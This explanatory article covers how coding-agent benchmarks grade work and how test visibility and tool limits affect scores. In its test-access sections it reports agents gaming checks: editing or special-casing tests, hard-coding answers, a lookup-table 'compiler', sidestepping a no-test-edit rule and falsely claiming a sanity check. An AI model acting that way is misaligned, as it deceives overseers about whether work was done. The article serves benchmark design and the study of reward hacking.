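# How evaluation harnesses for coding agents handle tool access, timeouts and comparability of scores

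## How a coding agent is run and graded

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to write, repair and operate software. The model only produces text, so the agent includes ordinary software that runs the commands the model writes and returns their output. The model can then read the result and try again. Since 2023, researchers and AI companies have measured coding agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming tasks with automatic tests. The usual result is a pass rate, the share of tasks the agent solved.

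Every run involves three pieces of software that are easy to confuse. The model reads and writes text. The agent harness, which many sources call a scaffold, supplies the model's prompt and tools, carries out its commands and manages how much of the earlier work stays in the model's input. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are agent harnesses. The evaluation harness starts an isolated environment, launches the agent on a task, enforces the benchmark's rules and grades the result.

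A score therefore belongs to a model, its reasoning-effort setting and its agent harness together. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports results for each such combination, which it calls a system. Changing the harness alone can change a score substantially. On a 300-task version of the SWE-bench benchmark, GPT-4 solved 2.7% of tasks in an early set-up that retrieved files and pasted them into the prompt, and 28.3% in the CodeR agent harness, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024).

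### One task, from issue to patch

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern that most later benchmarks follow. Its tasks come from GitHub, the site where many open-source projects keep their code. Each task is based on a pull request (a proposed change to a codebase) that the maintainers accepted, that resolved an issue (a public bug report or feature request) and that also edited the project's tests. The agent starts with the repository as it stood before the change, and the issue text is its assignment. The developers' edits to the code serve as the reference solution, and their edits to the test files supply the grading tests.

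One of these tasks comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. OpenAI reprints it as an example of a clear task. A user reported that the function `kernS` crashed on `(2*x)/(x-1)` because the code used the variable `kern` before giving it a value. The report included a few lines of Python that reproduce the crash.

The evaluation harness starts a container, a sealed-off Linux environment with its own files and processes, from an image that the SWE-bench maintainers built for this one task. The image has SymPy installed at the base commit, the version of the code on which the original developers built their fix, so the bug is still present. The agent harness then sends the model the issue text and some general instructions. The model sees neither the reference solution nor the grading tests.

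The loop begins when the model replies with a command, perhaps a search for `kernS` in the source files. The agent harness runs it in the container, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. Over the next few turns, a competent model would print the function, run the lines from the bug report to reproduce the crash, edit the file and run the same lines again. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) treats this cycle of command, text output and lasting changes to the environment as the defining feature of a class of systems. Apart from what it remembers from training, the model learns about the repository only by running commands and reading their output. A rule that forbids a command, or stops it halfway, therefore also withholds whatever the output would have shown.

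The run ends when the model signals that the work is finished or reaches a limit. The harness then grades a patch, a text file that lists the lines to remove from the code and the lines to add. The grade does not take into account the conversation or any packages the agent installed during the run.

Jimenez and colleagues set out the grading procedure step by step. The evaluation harness

1. resets the repository to the base commit,
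2. activates the software environment for that version of the project and installs the code,
3. applies the developers' changes to the test files,
4. applies the agent's patch on top,
5. runs the test files and parses the log into a list of tests, each with a status.

If the patch does not apply cleanly, the harness tries to fix its formatting and applies it again. If that fails too, the patch scores zero. The original harness ran in Python environments on the host machine. In 2024 the SWE-bench team and OpenAI moved it into containers, partly because unreliable set-ups had caused valid solutions to fail.

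### Fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests

The grader, the part of the evaluation harness that runs the tests and reads their output, counts only some of the tests in that log. While building the benchmark, Jimenez and colleagues ran each task's test files twice, once on the old code and once after applying the reference solution. Tests that failed the first time and passed the second are fail-to-pass tests, which check that the issue is gone. In the SymPy task, such a test asserts that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` returns `2*x/(x-1)`. Tests that passed both times are pass-to-pass tests, which check that the patch hasn't broken working code. The grader ignores any test that failed with the reference solution in place.

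The rule for "solved" is strict. If F is the set of fail-to-pass tests for a task and P the set of pass-to-pass tests, then

solved = 1 if every test in F and every test in P passes, and 0 otherwise.

The pass rate is the average of this value over all tasks. There is no partial credit, so a patch that fixes the bug but breaks one old test scores zero, the same as an empty patch. A test missing from the log counts as failed, so a grader crash or timeout looks the same in the record as a wrong answer. The median SWE-bench task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, so one unreliable test among the 52 can cause a correct patch to score zero.

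The tests also reflect choices made by the people who wrote them. In a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user pointed out that a function ignored its `copy` argument and asked whether this was intended. The grading test requires a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the maintainers chose in a discussion the agent cannot read. OpenAI judged the task nearly impossible. It violates the standard that Dan and colleagues set, which is that grading tests should accept any solution that does what the instruction asks and reject all others. Their own check requires the reference solution to pass every task and an empty patch to fail every task. This catches a broken grader, but it cannot catch a test that rejects good alternatives to the reference.

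### Grading the state of a machine

Terminal-Bench, a benchmark from a team at Stanford and the Laude Institute, covers command-line work that doesn't produce a tidy change to a repository. Its tasks at launch included building a Linux kernel from source, fitting two peaks in a spectrum from a laboratory instrument, and encrypting files with an unfamiliar tool whose manual the agent has to read. Each task is a folder containing an instruction, a container definition, a reference solution and a set of tests.

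Terminal-Bench differs from SWE-bench in what its tests examine. Its *Task Overview* explains that, in the original format, the evaluation harness copies the tests into the container after the agent has run, and the tests validate the final state of the terminal environment. A test might open a file the agent should have produced, or send a request to a server the agent should have left running. In Harbor, the evaluation harness that the same team released later, a script runs the tests and then writes a reward file, typically containing a 1 or a 0. Harbor's *Task Structure* also allows other numbers, so a task's developer can choose to give partial credit.

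Under this design, the answer includes installed packages, changed settings and running processes, but not the agent's claims about its work. In the spectrum task, an early agent missed that the data file did not use the usual units. It fitted the peaks in the wrong place, got meaningless values and claimed to have done a sanity check. Grading in place has a weakness, because the tests run on a machine that the agent could have altered. From version 3.0 on, Terminal-Bench moves the agent's output files to a separate container and grades them there.

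### Agent harnesses, from minimal to elaborate

mini-SWE-agent, from the group behind SWE-bench, is a small harness whose core loop takes about 100 lines of Python (*Notes on mini-swe-agent*, 2025). The model does everything, including reading and editing files, through one tool, the bash command line. Each command runs as a fresh process, so changing directory in one command has no effect on the next. The harness adds every command and output to the end of the conversation and never removes any of it. Its developers explain that older models needed more elaborate tools and that newer ones mostly do not.

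Because mini-SWE-agent is simple, it is useful for comparing models. The SWE-bench maintainers use it to run every model on their "Bash Only" leaderboard, so that differences in score come from the models. Even so, they warn that results from versions 1.x and 2.x are not necessarily comparable. Version 1.x extracts the command from the text of the model's reply, while 2.x uses tool calling, the structured format in which current models request actions. Version 1.x also sets the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, to zero where the model allows it, while 2.x does not set it. Terminal-Bench has its own neutral agent, Terminus, which gives the model a live terminal window and lets it send keystrokes. Unlike mini-SWE-agent, Terminus can operate interactive programs such as text editors, but it can also get stuck in one, as happened with GPT-4.1 in the kernel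 task.

Products that programmers use every day, such as Claude Code, Codex and the open-source OpenCode, are at the other end. They offer typed tools, which are separate functions for reading, searching or editing a file, each with named fields such as a path and a range of lines. Their prompts contain many pages of advice on how to work. They also use automatic compaction, which replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary when the conversation nears the model's length limit. This allows long tasks to continue when they would otherwise have to stop, but the summary may omit an error message the model needs later. Epoch AI adds that some harnesses set or adjust the model's reasoning effort in ways that an outside evaluator can't see or correct.

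A minimal harness comes closer to isolating the model, while a product harness comes closer to measuring what a customer gets. Published tables often mix results from both. For example, Dan and colleagues ran most Claude and GPT models in their developers' own harnesses, but Gemini and the open-weight models in mini-SWE-agent.

### The benchmarks and their standing in late 2026

Jimenez and colleagues released SWE-bench in October 2023 with 2,294 tasks, which they had filtered from about 90,000 pull requests to 12 Python projects. In their first tests, a search algorithm selected files and the model wrote its patch in a single reply, with no agent involved. The best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

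SWE-bench Verified followed in August 2024. OpenAI hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 tasks, discarded 68.3% for vague descriptions, unfair tests or other faults, and published 500 of the rest. GPT-4o's pass rate in the best harness rose from 16% on the full benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. Verified was then the standard figure in model announcements until February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting it. By then the best published score was 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models often failed. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Without cheating or remembering the original fixes, a model could therefore hardly have scored far above 84%. Every frontier model in the audit could also reproduce the fix or the exact task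 text for some tasks, which suggests those tasks were in its training data.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, a harder successor that Scale AI had released in 2025 with 731 public tasks in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. The best pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. The repaired edition by Dan and colleagues has 642 tasks. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code solves 99.4% of them, and the weakest of the 11 systems in their main comparison solves 87.2%. The full set still separates cheaper systems from each other, but the best ones score so close to 100% that it can barely rank them.

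Top scores on Terminal-Bench have stayed further below 100% because its maintainers keep replacing tasks. It began in May 2025 with 80 tasks, and version 4.0, released in August 2026, has 66. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro first on that version with 67.2%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%. Other systems score far lower, such as Gemini 3.7 Flash in mini-SWE-agent, which has 11.2% on a Snorkel AI leaderboard for the same version.

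### Where a rule can change the score

Many of a benchmark's rules fit in one short configuration file. The sample file in the Harbor documentation gives the agent 120 seconds, the grading tests another 120 seconds, and the container one processor, 2,048 megabytes of memory and an open internet connection. Someone has to choose each of those values for every task, and other choices sit in the agent harness or in the way the evaluators count results. In the order of a run, a rule can change the score through:

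- the contents of the container, such as installed packages or a version history that still includes the fix;
- the memory, processor and disk allowance;
- the prompt, including whether it mentions a time limit or forbids looking up solutions;
- the tools, the tests and the parts of the network that the agent can reach;
- the command timeout, which is 30 seconds by default in mini-SWE-agent and absent in OpenCode;
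- the task time limit, which was 50 minutes for Dan and colleagues and is eight hours in Terminal-Bench 4.0, and the treatment of unfinished work at the deadline;
- the place of grading, either the agent's own container or a clean one;
- the choice of grading tests, the time they may take and the code that reads their output;
- the treatment of crashed runs, which evaluators can repeat, count as failures or leave out;
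- the number of attempts per task and the method of averaging them.

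## Which tests the agent may run and see

Benchmarks differ in which tests a coding agent may run and see. Some early evaluations let the model run nothing. Most current ones let the agent run the project's existing tests and any tests it writes, but hide the grading tests. A few give the agent the grading tests, or report their results and allow another attempt. The more an agent knows about the grading tests, the more a pass reflects its ability to satisfy those tests rather than its understanding of the task.

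### Writing a patch without running anything

Jimenez and colleagues produced the first SWE-bench results with models working this way. The model got no feedback on whether its patch worked, or even whether it was a valid patch file. The evaluation harness could apply only 988 of Claude 2's 2,281 patches, 302 of them after repairing faulty line counts or surrounding text. Even when the prompt contained exactly the files that the reference solution edits, Claude 2 solved only 4.8% of tasks.

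A score from this setting measures both how well a model can work out a fix by reading and how accurately it can write a patch file.

### Running existing tests and writing new ones

SWE-bench withholds the tests that the developers added or changed, but it does not restrict what a model may run. Once agent harnesses gave models a shell, the models could run whatever the repository already contained.

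An agent can run the existing tests to check whether its patch has broken something. Brand and Denain (2025) explain in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that pass-to-pass tests come from the project's own suite. An agent that picks the right test files can therefore check much of what it will be graded on in advance. It can't do this for the fail-to-pass tests, which are either missing from the repository or present in an older version that expects the old behavior.

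To check the new behavior, the agent has to write its own test, such as a script that reproduces the SymPy crash. The test shows whether the code does what the agent believes the issue asks for. If the agent has misread the issue, the code and the test will contain the same mistake, and the test will pass. The score therefore also measures how well the agent interprets the issue and chooses its checks.

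Agents depend on their own checks in Terminal-Bench too, because the grading tests are added only after the agent has finished. The spectrum task, for example, has no project test suite, so there was no existing test that could have exposed the misplaced peaks.

Tests for existing behavior can reveal what the tests for a new task expect. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents a series of requests on one codebase. In the first run, the harness graded each request inside the agent's own container and left the tests there, so the agent could read human-written tests for all earlier requests. In the second run, the harness graded a throwaway copy instead. The fail-to-pass tests for the current request stayed hidden in both runs. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, the two models with clean runs under both conditions, scored 4 to 5 points higher when the earlier tests were visible. The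 paper attributes the difference to the tests catching regressions and revealing names, function signatures and conventions that the next request's tests assumed.

When agents write tests, they change the project's test files, and those changes can conflict with the grader's hidden tests. Dan and colleagues found 44 runs on the original SWE-Bench Pro that failed for this reason. In a task from flipt, a Go project, every correct patch updates a sample configuration file that the tests use, and the hidden tests came with their own edit to the same file. The old grader tried to apply that edit on top of the agent's version, failed, and scored the task as unsolved. The repaired grader first restores every file that the hidden tests will change and removes agent-written test files that collide with them.

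This replaced a line in the prompt that told agents not to edit tests. Such a line is weak protection. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reproduces a Django task in which an agent under a similar constraint created a new file in the test directory and ran it.

### Open grading tests and second attempts

In *Commit0* (2024), the agent has to rebuild an entire software library and can run any number of the library's unit tests while it works. It also gets output from a linter and a type checker, which find errors without running the code, and a coverage report, which lists the lines that the tests exercise. According to *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026), the requirements come as PDFs with text and images. Early agents passed some of the supplied tests but could not rebuild a complete library.

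Under this rule, the tests are part of the specification. An agent can look up what a function should return for an empty list if a test covers that case. The score measures how much of a known test suite the agent can satisfy, which is demanding for a whole library. The score is weaker evidence about behavior the suite doesn't test.

The polyglot benchmark of Aider, an open-source coding assistant, has 225 exercises in several programming languages. Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* explains that if the tests fail, the model receives the error messages and a prompt to fix the code. The prompt also says that the tests are correct and that the model should not try to change them. The main score is the pass rate after the second attempt.

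A failure message often contains both the expected value and the actual one, which reveals part of the tests to the model. The second attempt therefore uses information that an independent second try would not have. The Aider score measures a model's ability to write code and then correct it from an error report. Aider's result files also record the pass rate after the first attempt, which is the better figure to compare with a benchmark that gives no feedback.

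### Why designers choose different rules

Designers defend both hidden and visible tests as realistic. Brand and Denain consider the SWE-bench set-up realistic because the model receives the codebase and bug report that a maintainer would see before the fix. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave agents full access to the grading tests, partly because developers commonly have access to unit tests. Developers rarely have a test for a newly reported bug, but they often have a complete suite when they reimplement an existing library.

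A benchmark that grades by running tests also takes effort to set up, because it needs a working installation of each project. Jimenez and colleagues built theirs by hand, one for each release version of a project, because building one for every task would have been too much work. Checks on the installations and the test results then eliminated about four-fifths of their 11,407 candidate tasks.

If agents may run code, the installation must also support any software they bring. Dan and colleagues had to add system packages to some of their older images before the agent harnesses Pi and OpenCode would install. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) employed professional engineers to build images for the original *SWE-Bench Pro* in which any agent could run the project's tests. They then ran the reference solution's tests several times and dropped tasks with inconsistent results.

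A task that depends on the outside world still needs work after release. *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* (Merrill and Shaw, 2025) describes a task in the first Terminal-Bench that involved downloading a video from YouTube. The site kept changing its defenses against bots, so a solution that worked one day might fail the next.

The main argument for hiding tests is that agents may fit their code to the tests instead of doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the measured score in a way the designer did not intend. *Research Update* (2025), by the AI evaluation organization METR, describes a study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on real pull requests without seeing the tests. METR expected hiding the tests to make reward hacking much less likely.

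### How often agents fit the tests they can see

Zhong and colleagues measured this directly by making tests impossible to pass honestly. They took tasks from SWE-bench Verified and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of algorithm problems, and had a language model alter the tests to contradict the task. The "one-off" version changes a single expected value, so a function that should return 2 has to return 3 to pass. The "conflicting" version keeps the original check and adds a second one that requires a different result for the same input. They kept 349 SWE-bench tasks after confirming that the reference solution and an empty patch both failed the altered tests.

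The prompt told agents not to change the tests and to stop if they found an incorrect one. An agent that followed these instructions would score zero, so Zhong and colleagues counted every pass as cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the "one-off" SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the "conflicting" ones.

In the conflicting version, the Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of tricks. In one Django task, where a test required a value to equal two different strings, GPT-5 wrote a class whose objects count as equal to any string.

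These results come from agents that could read and change the test files. Zhong and colleagues compared this with two stricter rules:

- With hidden tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original, unaltered tasks.
- With read-only tests, which the researchers enforced by restoring the original files before scoring, performance on the original tasks recovered. Editing tests no longer worked, which helped most with models like Claude Opus 4.1 that relied on it. Agents could still write special cases for particular tests or change how objects compare.

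Some of the drop under hidden tests may reflect cheating on ordinary tasks when tests are open, rather than the value of legitimate information. The researchers ran an automated monitor on successful attempts at the unaltered tasks with open tests, then read some of the transcripts it flagged. Most of the transcripts they read did contain cheating.

Similarly, letting agents submit up to ten times, with a report of the failed tests each time, raised the average pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%. It also raised cheating on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%.

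Prompt wording made a much larger difference for some models. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under the loosest prompt, which asked it to implement the function and pass all tests. It cheated 1% of the time under the strictest prompt, which told it to stop and explain any faulty test. For o3, the rate fell from above 85% to 33%. Aider's retry prompt, which says the tests are correct, is closer to the loosest one. The amount of test-fitting could therefore differ considerably between two benchmarks with the same access rule.

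The ImpossibleBench rates apply to 2025 models on tasks with no honest way to pass. For comparison with ordinary tasks, *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems with test files they could read and edit, and secretly held back some of the tests. On the 145 problems with sound tests, Codex with GPT-5 hard-coded test answers in 0.7% of cases, Claude Code with Sonnet 4 in 2.1%, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro in none. On the other nine, which had faulty tests that mostly rejected some valid answers, the agents hard-coded answers to four, three and two problems respectively. Nine problems is a small sample, but the difference is large and suggests that agents fit visible tests mainly when an honest solution doesn't pass.

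On long tasks, visible tests can mislead even without deliberate cheating. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, set 30 tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel, and gave each task two test suites. The visible suite checks features one at a time. For a database, it tests selecting, joining and grouping separately. The hidden suite combines them in single queries, which the specification also requires. The researchers measure the difference

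Δ = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on hidden tests.

A program that meets the whole specification has Δ = 0, as the reference solutions do. The agents came close to a perfect score on the visible tests, but Claude Code scored about 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests. The gap was wider on larger projects, with its 90th percentile rising by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The worst cases included a 2,900-line "compiler" that only looked up memorized test inputs.

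Zhao and colleagues call Δ the reward hacking gap. The name is too strong, since an agent can build each feature in good faith and still fail to make them work together. *Countdown-Code* (2026), another study of reward hacking, warns that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not by itself evidence of hacking. Weaker models had larger gaps, which honest mistakes would also produce. Whatever the cause, the agents' scores were nearly the same on the visible suite but clearly different on the hidden one.

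### Hidden tests that require unstated behavior

Hidden tests have the opposite weakness, because an agent can't meet a requirement that appears only in a file it can't read. Jimenez and colleagues anticipated part of the problem and excluded tasks whose tests call a function or class that the reference solution introduces, since nobody could guess its name. That filter doesn't catch tests that require exact wording, such as the scikit-learn warning, or that check unusual cases.

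Brand and Denain estimated in June 2025 that 5% to 10% of SWE-bench Verified tasks were flawed. They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five leaderboard entries solved, and judged 14 invalid. In one of these, the issue described a failure with negative hours, while the tests also covered negative minutes. The estimate was too low, because the tasks that OpenAI later found faulty in its audit alone make up about 16% of the benchmark.

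Deng and colleagues tried to solve the problem for SWE-Bench Pro by telling agents more about what the hidden tests check for. Each task includes a list of requirements, partly based on the tests, and, where needed, the names and signatures of new functions. In one task, the agent must add Google Books as a data source for Open Library, an online book catalog. The requirements specify the function name `stage_from_google_books`, the exact form of a web address and the files to change. If a test checks for a particular error message, the requirements include it.

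Without these additions, GPT-5's pass rate fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that reject valid alternatives. That probably explains much of it, but the requirements also guide the agent to the right files and break the work into steps, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

The additions were also incomplete. Dan and colleagues audited all 731 public tasks and repaired or removed 480. The table gives the main defect in each.

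| Defect | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something missing from the instruction | 119 | 22 |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Instruction gives away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Fault in the grader or container | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

For 223 of the 480 tasks, the only specific repair was to grading files, often to make the grader run fewer irrelevant tests, so the total doesn't mean that two-thirds of the benchmark gave wrong grades. The 141 tasks with unstated requirements, 19% of the benchmark, are more directly relevant to test access because their hidden tests could reject a solution that followed the instruction.

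In one of them, from the security scanner vuls, the agent must list the applications installed on a Mac. A hidden test supplies an application at `/System/Applications/Sample.app` whose name fields the scanner cannot read. The test passes only if the scanner reports the name `Sample`, which the reference solution gets by removing `.app` from the folder name.

The original instruction told agents to preserve names exactly as returned and trim only whitespace, and didn't mention removing the `.app` extension. Two of the systems in the audit sensibly fell back on the folder name and reported `Sample.app`, which the test rejected. No system solved the task. Dan and colleagues then added to the instruction that the scanner should use the folder name without its `.app` extension and leave unreadable fields empty. They didn't change the hidden test, and all five systems they tried on the new version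 passed.

Under the other access rules, an agent given the same faulty task could have read the test or received its error message. It would then have seen the expected name and removed the suffix in one more edit. The score would have gone up, and nobody would have had a reason to look at the instruction. That edit resembles the special-casing that Zhong and colleagues count as cheating, but here it gives the result the developers wanted.

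The engineers on the audit required each instruction to describe any behavior that the reference solution adds and a hidden test checks, but not how the reference solution implements it. For repairs to flagged tasks, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution wrote a solution from the new text. The repair went into the benchmark only if that solution passed. The team did not change tests to match an instruction.

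Repairs of this kind can go too far, because an instruction that lists every value the tests check comes close to restating the tests. Dan and colleagues found 22 tasks that revealed too much, including one from the email program Tutanota that told the agent which error-handling block to change in which function. They rewrote it to describe only the errors that the program should report. When a test depended on how the developers happened to write their code, any fair description would have revealed the solution, so they removed the task.

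## Experiments that take away test execution or other tools

An agent that can't see the grading tests can still run the project's existing tests and write its own. To measure how much this helps, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, told three agents not to run tests on 200 SWE-bench tasks. The average pass rate of the two commercial agents fell by only 1.25 points. Other researchers removed the tools for reading and editing files but left the shell, and some models' scores fell far more.

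### Fixing bugs without running tests

Lin and colleagues first counted how often agents run tests when they are free to do so. They collected 7,745 traces (complete logs of an agent's work) from the SWE-bench leaderboard, covering four agent harnesses and 12 models. The agents ran tests an average of 8.8 times per task. GPT-5.2 in mini-SWE-agent averaged 2.0 test runs, while Claude 4 Sonnet in OpenHands, another open-source harness, averaged 18.7.

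Test runs late in a task passed more often than early ones. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet in OpenHands, the share that passed rose from 42% to 72%. Lin and colleagues suggest that agents learn to choose better tests as they work. Part of the rise probably has a simpler cause, since a test that reproduces a bug should fail before the fix and pass after it.

For the main experiment they used Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, and OpenCode with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a much weaker open-weight model. The tasks were the first 100 in SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset, and the first 100 in SWE-bench Verified. Each agent tried each task once at each of five levels of access, which makes 3,000 attempts:

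- **Prohibited.** The prompt forbids running tests or project scripts, and the container lacks the project's dependencies. The agent can still read, search and edit files, and run trivial Python commands.
- **Quota 1 and Quota 3.** The prompt grants a budget of one or three points. A test run costs one point and a script 0.3.
- **Cost-aware.** The prompt allows any number of runs but asks the agent to consider whether each is worth its cost.
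- **Unrestricted.** The prompt sets no limit.

The official evaluation harness graded every patch in a clean container, so the missing dependencies could affect the agent's work but not the grading. The table gives pass rates in percent, which are also the numbers of tasks solved because each cell covers 100 tasks.

| Agent harness and tasks | Prohibited | Quota 1 | Quota 3 | Cost-aware | Unrestricted |
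|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Lite | 63 | 61 | 62 | 63 | 64 |
| Claude Code, Verified | 64 | 64 | 65 | 67 | 67 |
| Codex, Lite | 74 | 68 | 69 | 71 | 73 |
| Codex, Verified | 73 | 72 | 73 | 71 | 75 |
| OpenCode, Lite | 7 | 14 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| OpenCode, Verified | 13 | 17 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

The 1.25 points are the average of the four gaps for Claude Code and Codex, which are 1, 3, −1 and 2 points. OpenCode's two gaps cancel out. The difference between the first and last columns was not significant in any row under a paired test. Of the 600 pairs of attempts across all three agents, 29 succeeded only with unrestricted execution, 24 succeeded only without execution, and 547 had the same result both ways.

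The reduction in tokens and time depended heavily on the agent. Without execution, Claude Code used 56% fewer tokens on Lite and 62% fewer on Verified, and finished in about half the time. Codex used 13.5% fewer tokens on Lite and about 1% fewer on Verified, where it took as long as it did with execution. Even when execution was unlimited, Codex ran only about three tests per task, and it used roughly half a million tokens with or without execution. An operator who forbids execution also doesn't have to build a working installation of every project for the agent.

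### Whether the agents obeyed

The quotas existed only in the prompt, and agents largely ignored them. With a quota of one test run, Claude Code started more than six per task. OpenCode started 12.9 per task on Lite, more than the 10.7 it started without a quota.

This undermines the paper's explanation of why OpenCode did best under Quota 1. Lin and colleagues attribute the result to a single well-chosen test run, which would leave more room in the model's limited context, but by their own counts OpenCode did not limit itself to one run. The quota prompt did have an effect, since OpenCode produced a non-empty patch for 74 of the Lite tasks under Quota 1 and for only 50 without restrictions. But that effect didn't come from fewer test runs, so the middle columns of the table can't show how much a small amount of execution helps.

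Agents followed the outright ban much better. Codex started almost no tests. Claude Code started about 0.8 per task and got a usable pass or fail from about half of them. With free access, it got about five usable results per task.

To rule out these violations as an explanation, Lin and colleagues repeated the Claude Code runs on Verified. This time they configured Claude Code to refuse test commands, such as any beginning with `pytest`, but still allow file editing and read-only shell commands. It solved 63 tasks, compared with 67 when execution was unrestricted. On the 84 Verified tasks where Claude Code had fully obeyed the original ban, it solved 61.9% without execution and 66.7% with it.

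The three estimates of the loss for Claude Code on Verified are 3, 4 and 4.8 points. They aren't independent, because all three use the same unrestricted run, but the best guess for this agent and task set is closer to four points than to one.

### How far the result reaches

A test that finds no significant difference doesn't show that two conditions are equal. With 100 tasks, it can easily miss a real loss of several points. Lin and colleagues therefore also tested for equivalence, which requires the data to rule out any difference larger than a chosen margin. They set the margin at five points and required the whole 90% confidence interval to lie within it. Only Codex on Verified met this condition, with an interval from −0.8 to +4.8 points. The results in the other five rows were too uncertain to show equivalence.

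All the tasks are bug fixes in Python projects. Lin and colleagues say that execution may matter more for work such as performance tuning, where a programmer has to measure the running code. The experiment would make no sense on much of Terminal-Bench, since an agent can't, for example, build a Linux kernel without running the build.

Memorization could also make execution look less useful than it is. A model that remembers a fix has no need to test its way to it, and OpenAI's 2026 audit found that frontier models could reproduce some fixes from Verified. Lin and colleagues give two reasons to think memorization isn't the main explanation:

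1. The patches an agent wrote with and without execution were usually different. They were identical in 24% of cases for Claude Code and 1% for Codex. This makes word-for-word recall unlikely as the main cause, but a model could still remember which file to change, or roughly how.
2. Qwen2.5-Coder's training data ends before the release of SWE-bench Verified, and its pass rate didn't depend on execution either. This argument is weak. Verified is a selection from tasks that Jimenez and colleagues had published in 2023, and the fixes were on GitHub before that.

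### Why the agents' own tests changed so little

Running code can help an agent find a bug, since a crash or stack trace can show where it is. The commercial agents hardly needed that help on these tasks. Among the tasks they solved both with and without execution, they edited at least one of the right files more than 95% of the time in either condition. Many of the fixes were also short, with 54% to 66% of the commercial agents' attempts consisting of a single edit.

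Running tests could also catch a bad patch before the agent submits it. Lin and colleagues looked at tasks that an agent failed under both conditions after running tests on its edits. In 65 of 80 such cases for Claude Code, and all 52 for Codex, the tests the agent chose passed at least once, but the final patch failed the grading tests. A single pass at any point in the run was enough to count, and it may have come from an old test unrelated to the bug. Even so, these agents often could not tell from passing tests that they had failed.

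The Verified sample showed no sign that execution helps more on complicated bugs. In 13 of its tasks, the reference solution changed at least four separate places in the code. Claude Code solved six of these tasks without execution and three with it, but 13 tasks are too few to show that execution hurts.

### Why the source of a test matters

In *EXECCRITIC*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried to overcome the main weakness of an agent's own tests, which is that they can be based on the agent's misreading of the issue. For example, an agent that overlooks the case of an empty list may leave it out of both its patch and all its tests.

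Their system, ExecCritic, gives the job of writing the test to a separate agent:

1. The test agent reads the issue and the old code and writes a test. It never sees the repair agent's work.
2. The evaluation harness runs this test on the old code and accepts it only if it fails there.
3. The repair agent writes a first patch from the issue, without the supplied test.
4. The harness runs the test on the patch and returns the output. The repair agent can revise its patch up to five times, but it can't read or change the test.
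5. The work ends when the test passes, the repair agent submits anyway, or it runs out of revisions. The official grading tests then decide whether the task counts as solved.

If the test agent can't produce a test that fails on the old code, the first patch goes straight to grading. The baseline is the pass rate of the first patches. The repair agent may run commands while writing those patches, so the experiment measures what a supplied test adds to ordinary execution, not the value of execution as a whole.

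Each pass rate in the table is an average over three repair runs. The last column comes from a reference condition in which the repair agent received feedback from the true fail-to-pass tests.

| Repair model and benchmark | No supplied test | Test by Qwen3.5-35B | Test by GPT-5.6 | True fail-to-pass tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, SWE-bench Verified | 81.5 | – | 85.7 | 89.7 |
| GPT-5.6, SWE-Bench Pro | 61.6 | – | 62.3 | 73.4 |
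| Qwen3.5-35B, SWE-bench Verified | 61.2 | 57.3 | 65.3 | 69.4 |

Generated tests raised GPT-5.6's score by 4.2 points on Verified and 0.7 on Pro, while feedback from the true tests raised it by 8.2 points on Verified and 11.8 on Pro. Qwen3.5-35B, a smaller open-weight model, scored 3.9 points lower when it had to satisfy tests written by another copy of itself.

Test quality explains the difference. Tao and colleagues call a generated test successful if it fails on the old code and passes once the reference solution is applied. GPT-5.6 wrote such a test for 87.8% of the Verified tasks, and Qwen3.5-35B for 22.2%. During the repair, the harness can check only that a test fails on the old code, because checking that it passes on the fixed code would require the secret reference solution. It therefore also accepts tests that fail for the wrong reason, perhaps because they check for behavior that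 wasn't requested in the issue. Such a test can fail on a correct patch, and the agent may then change code that was already right.

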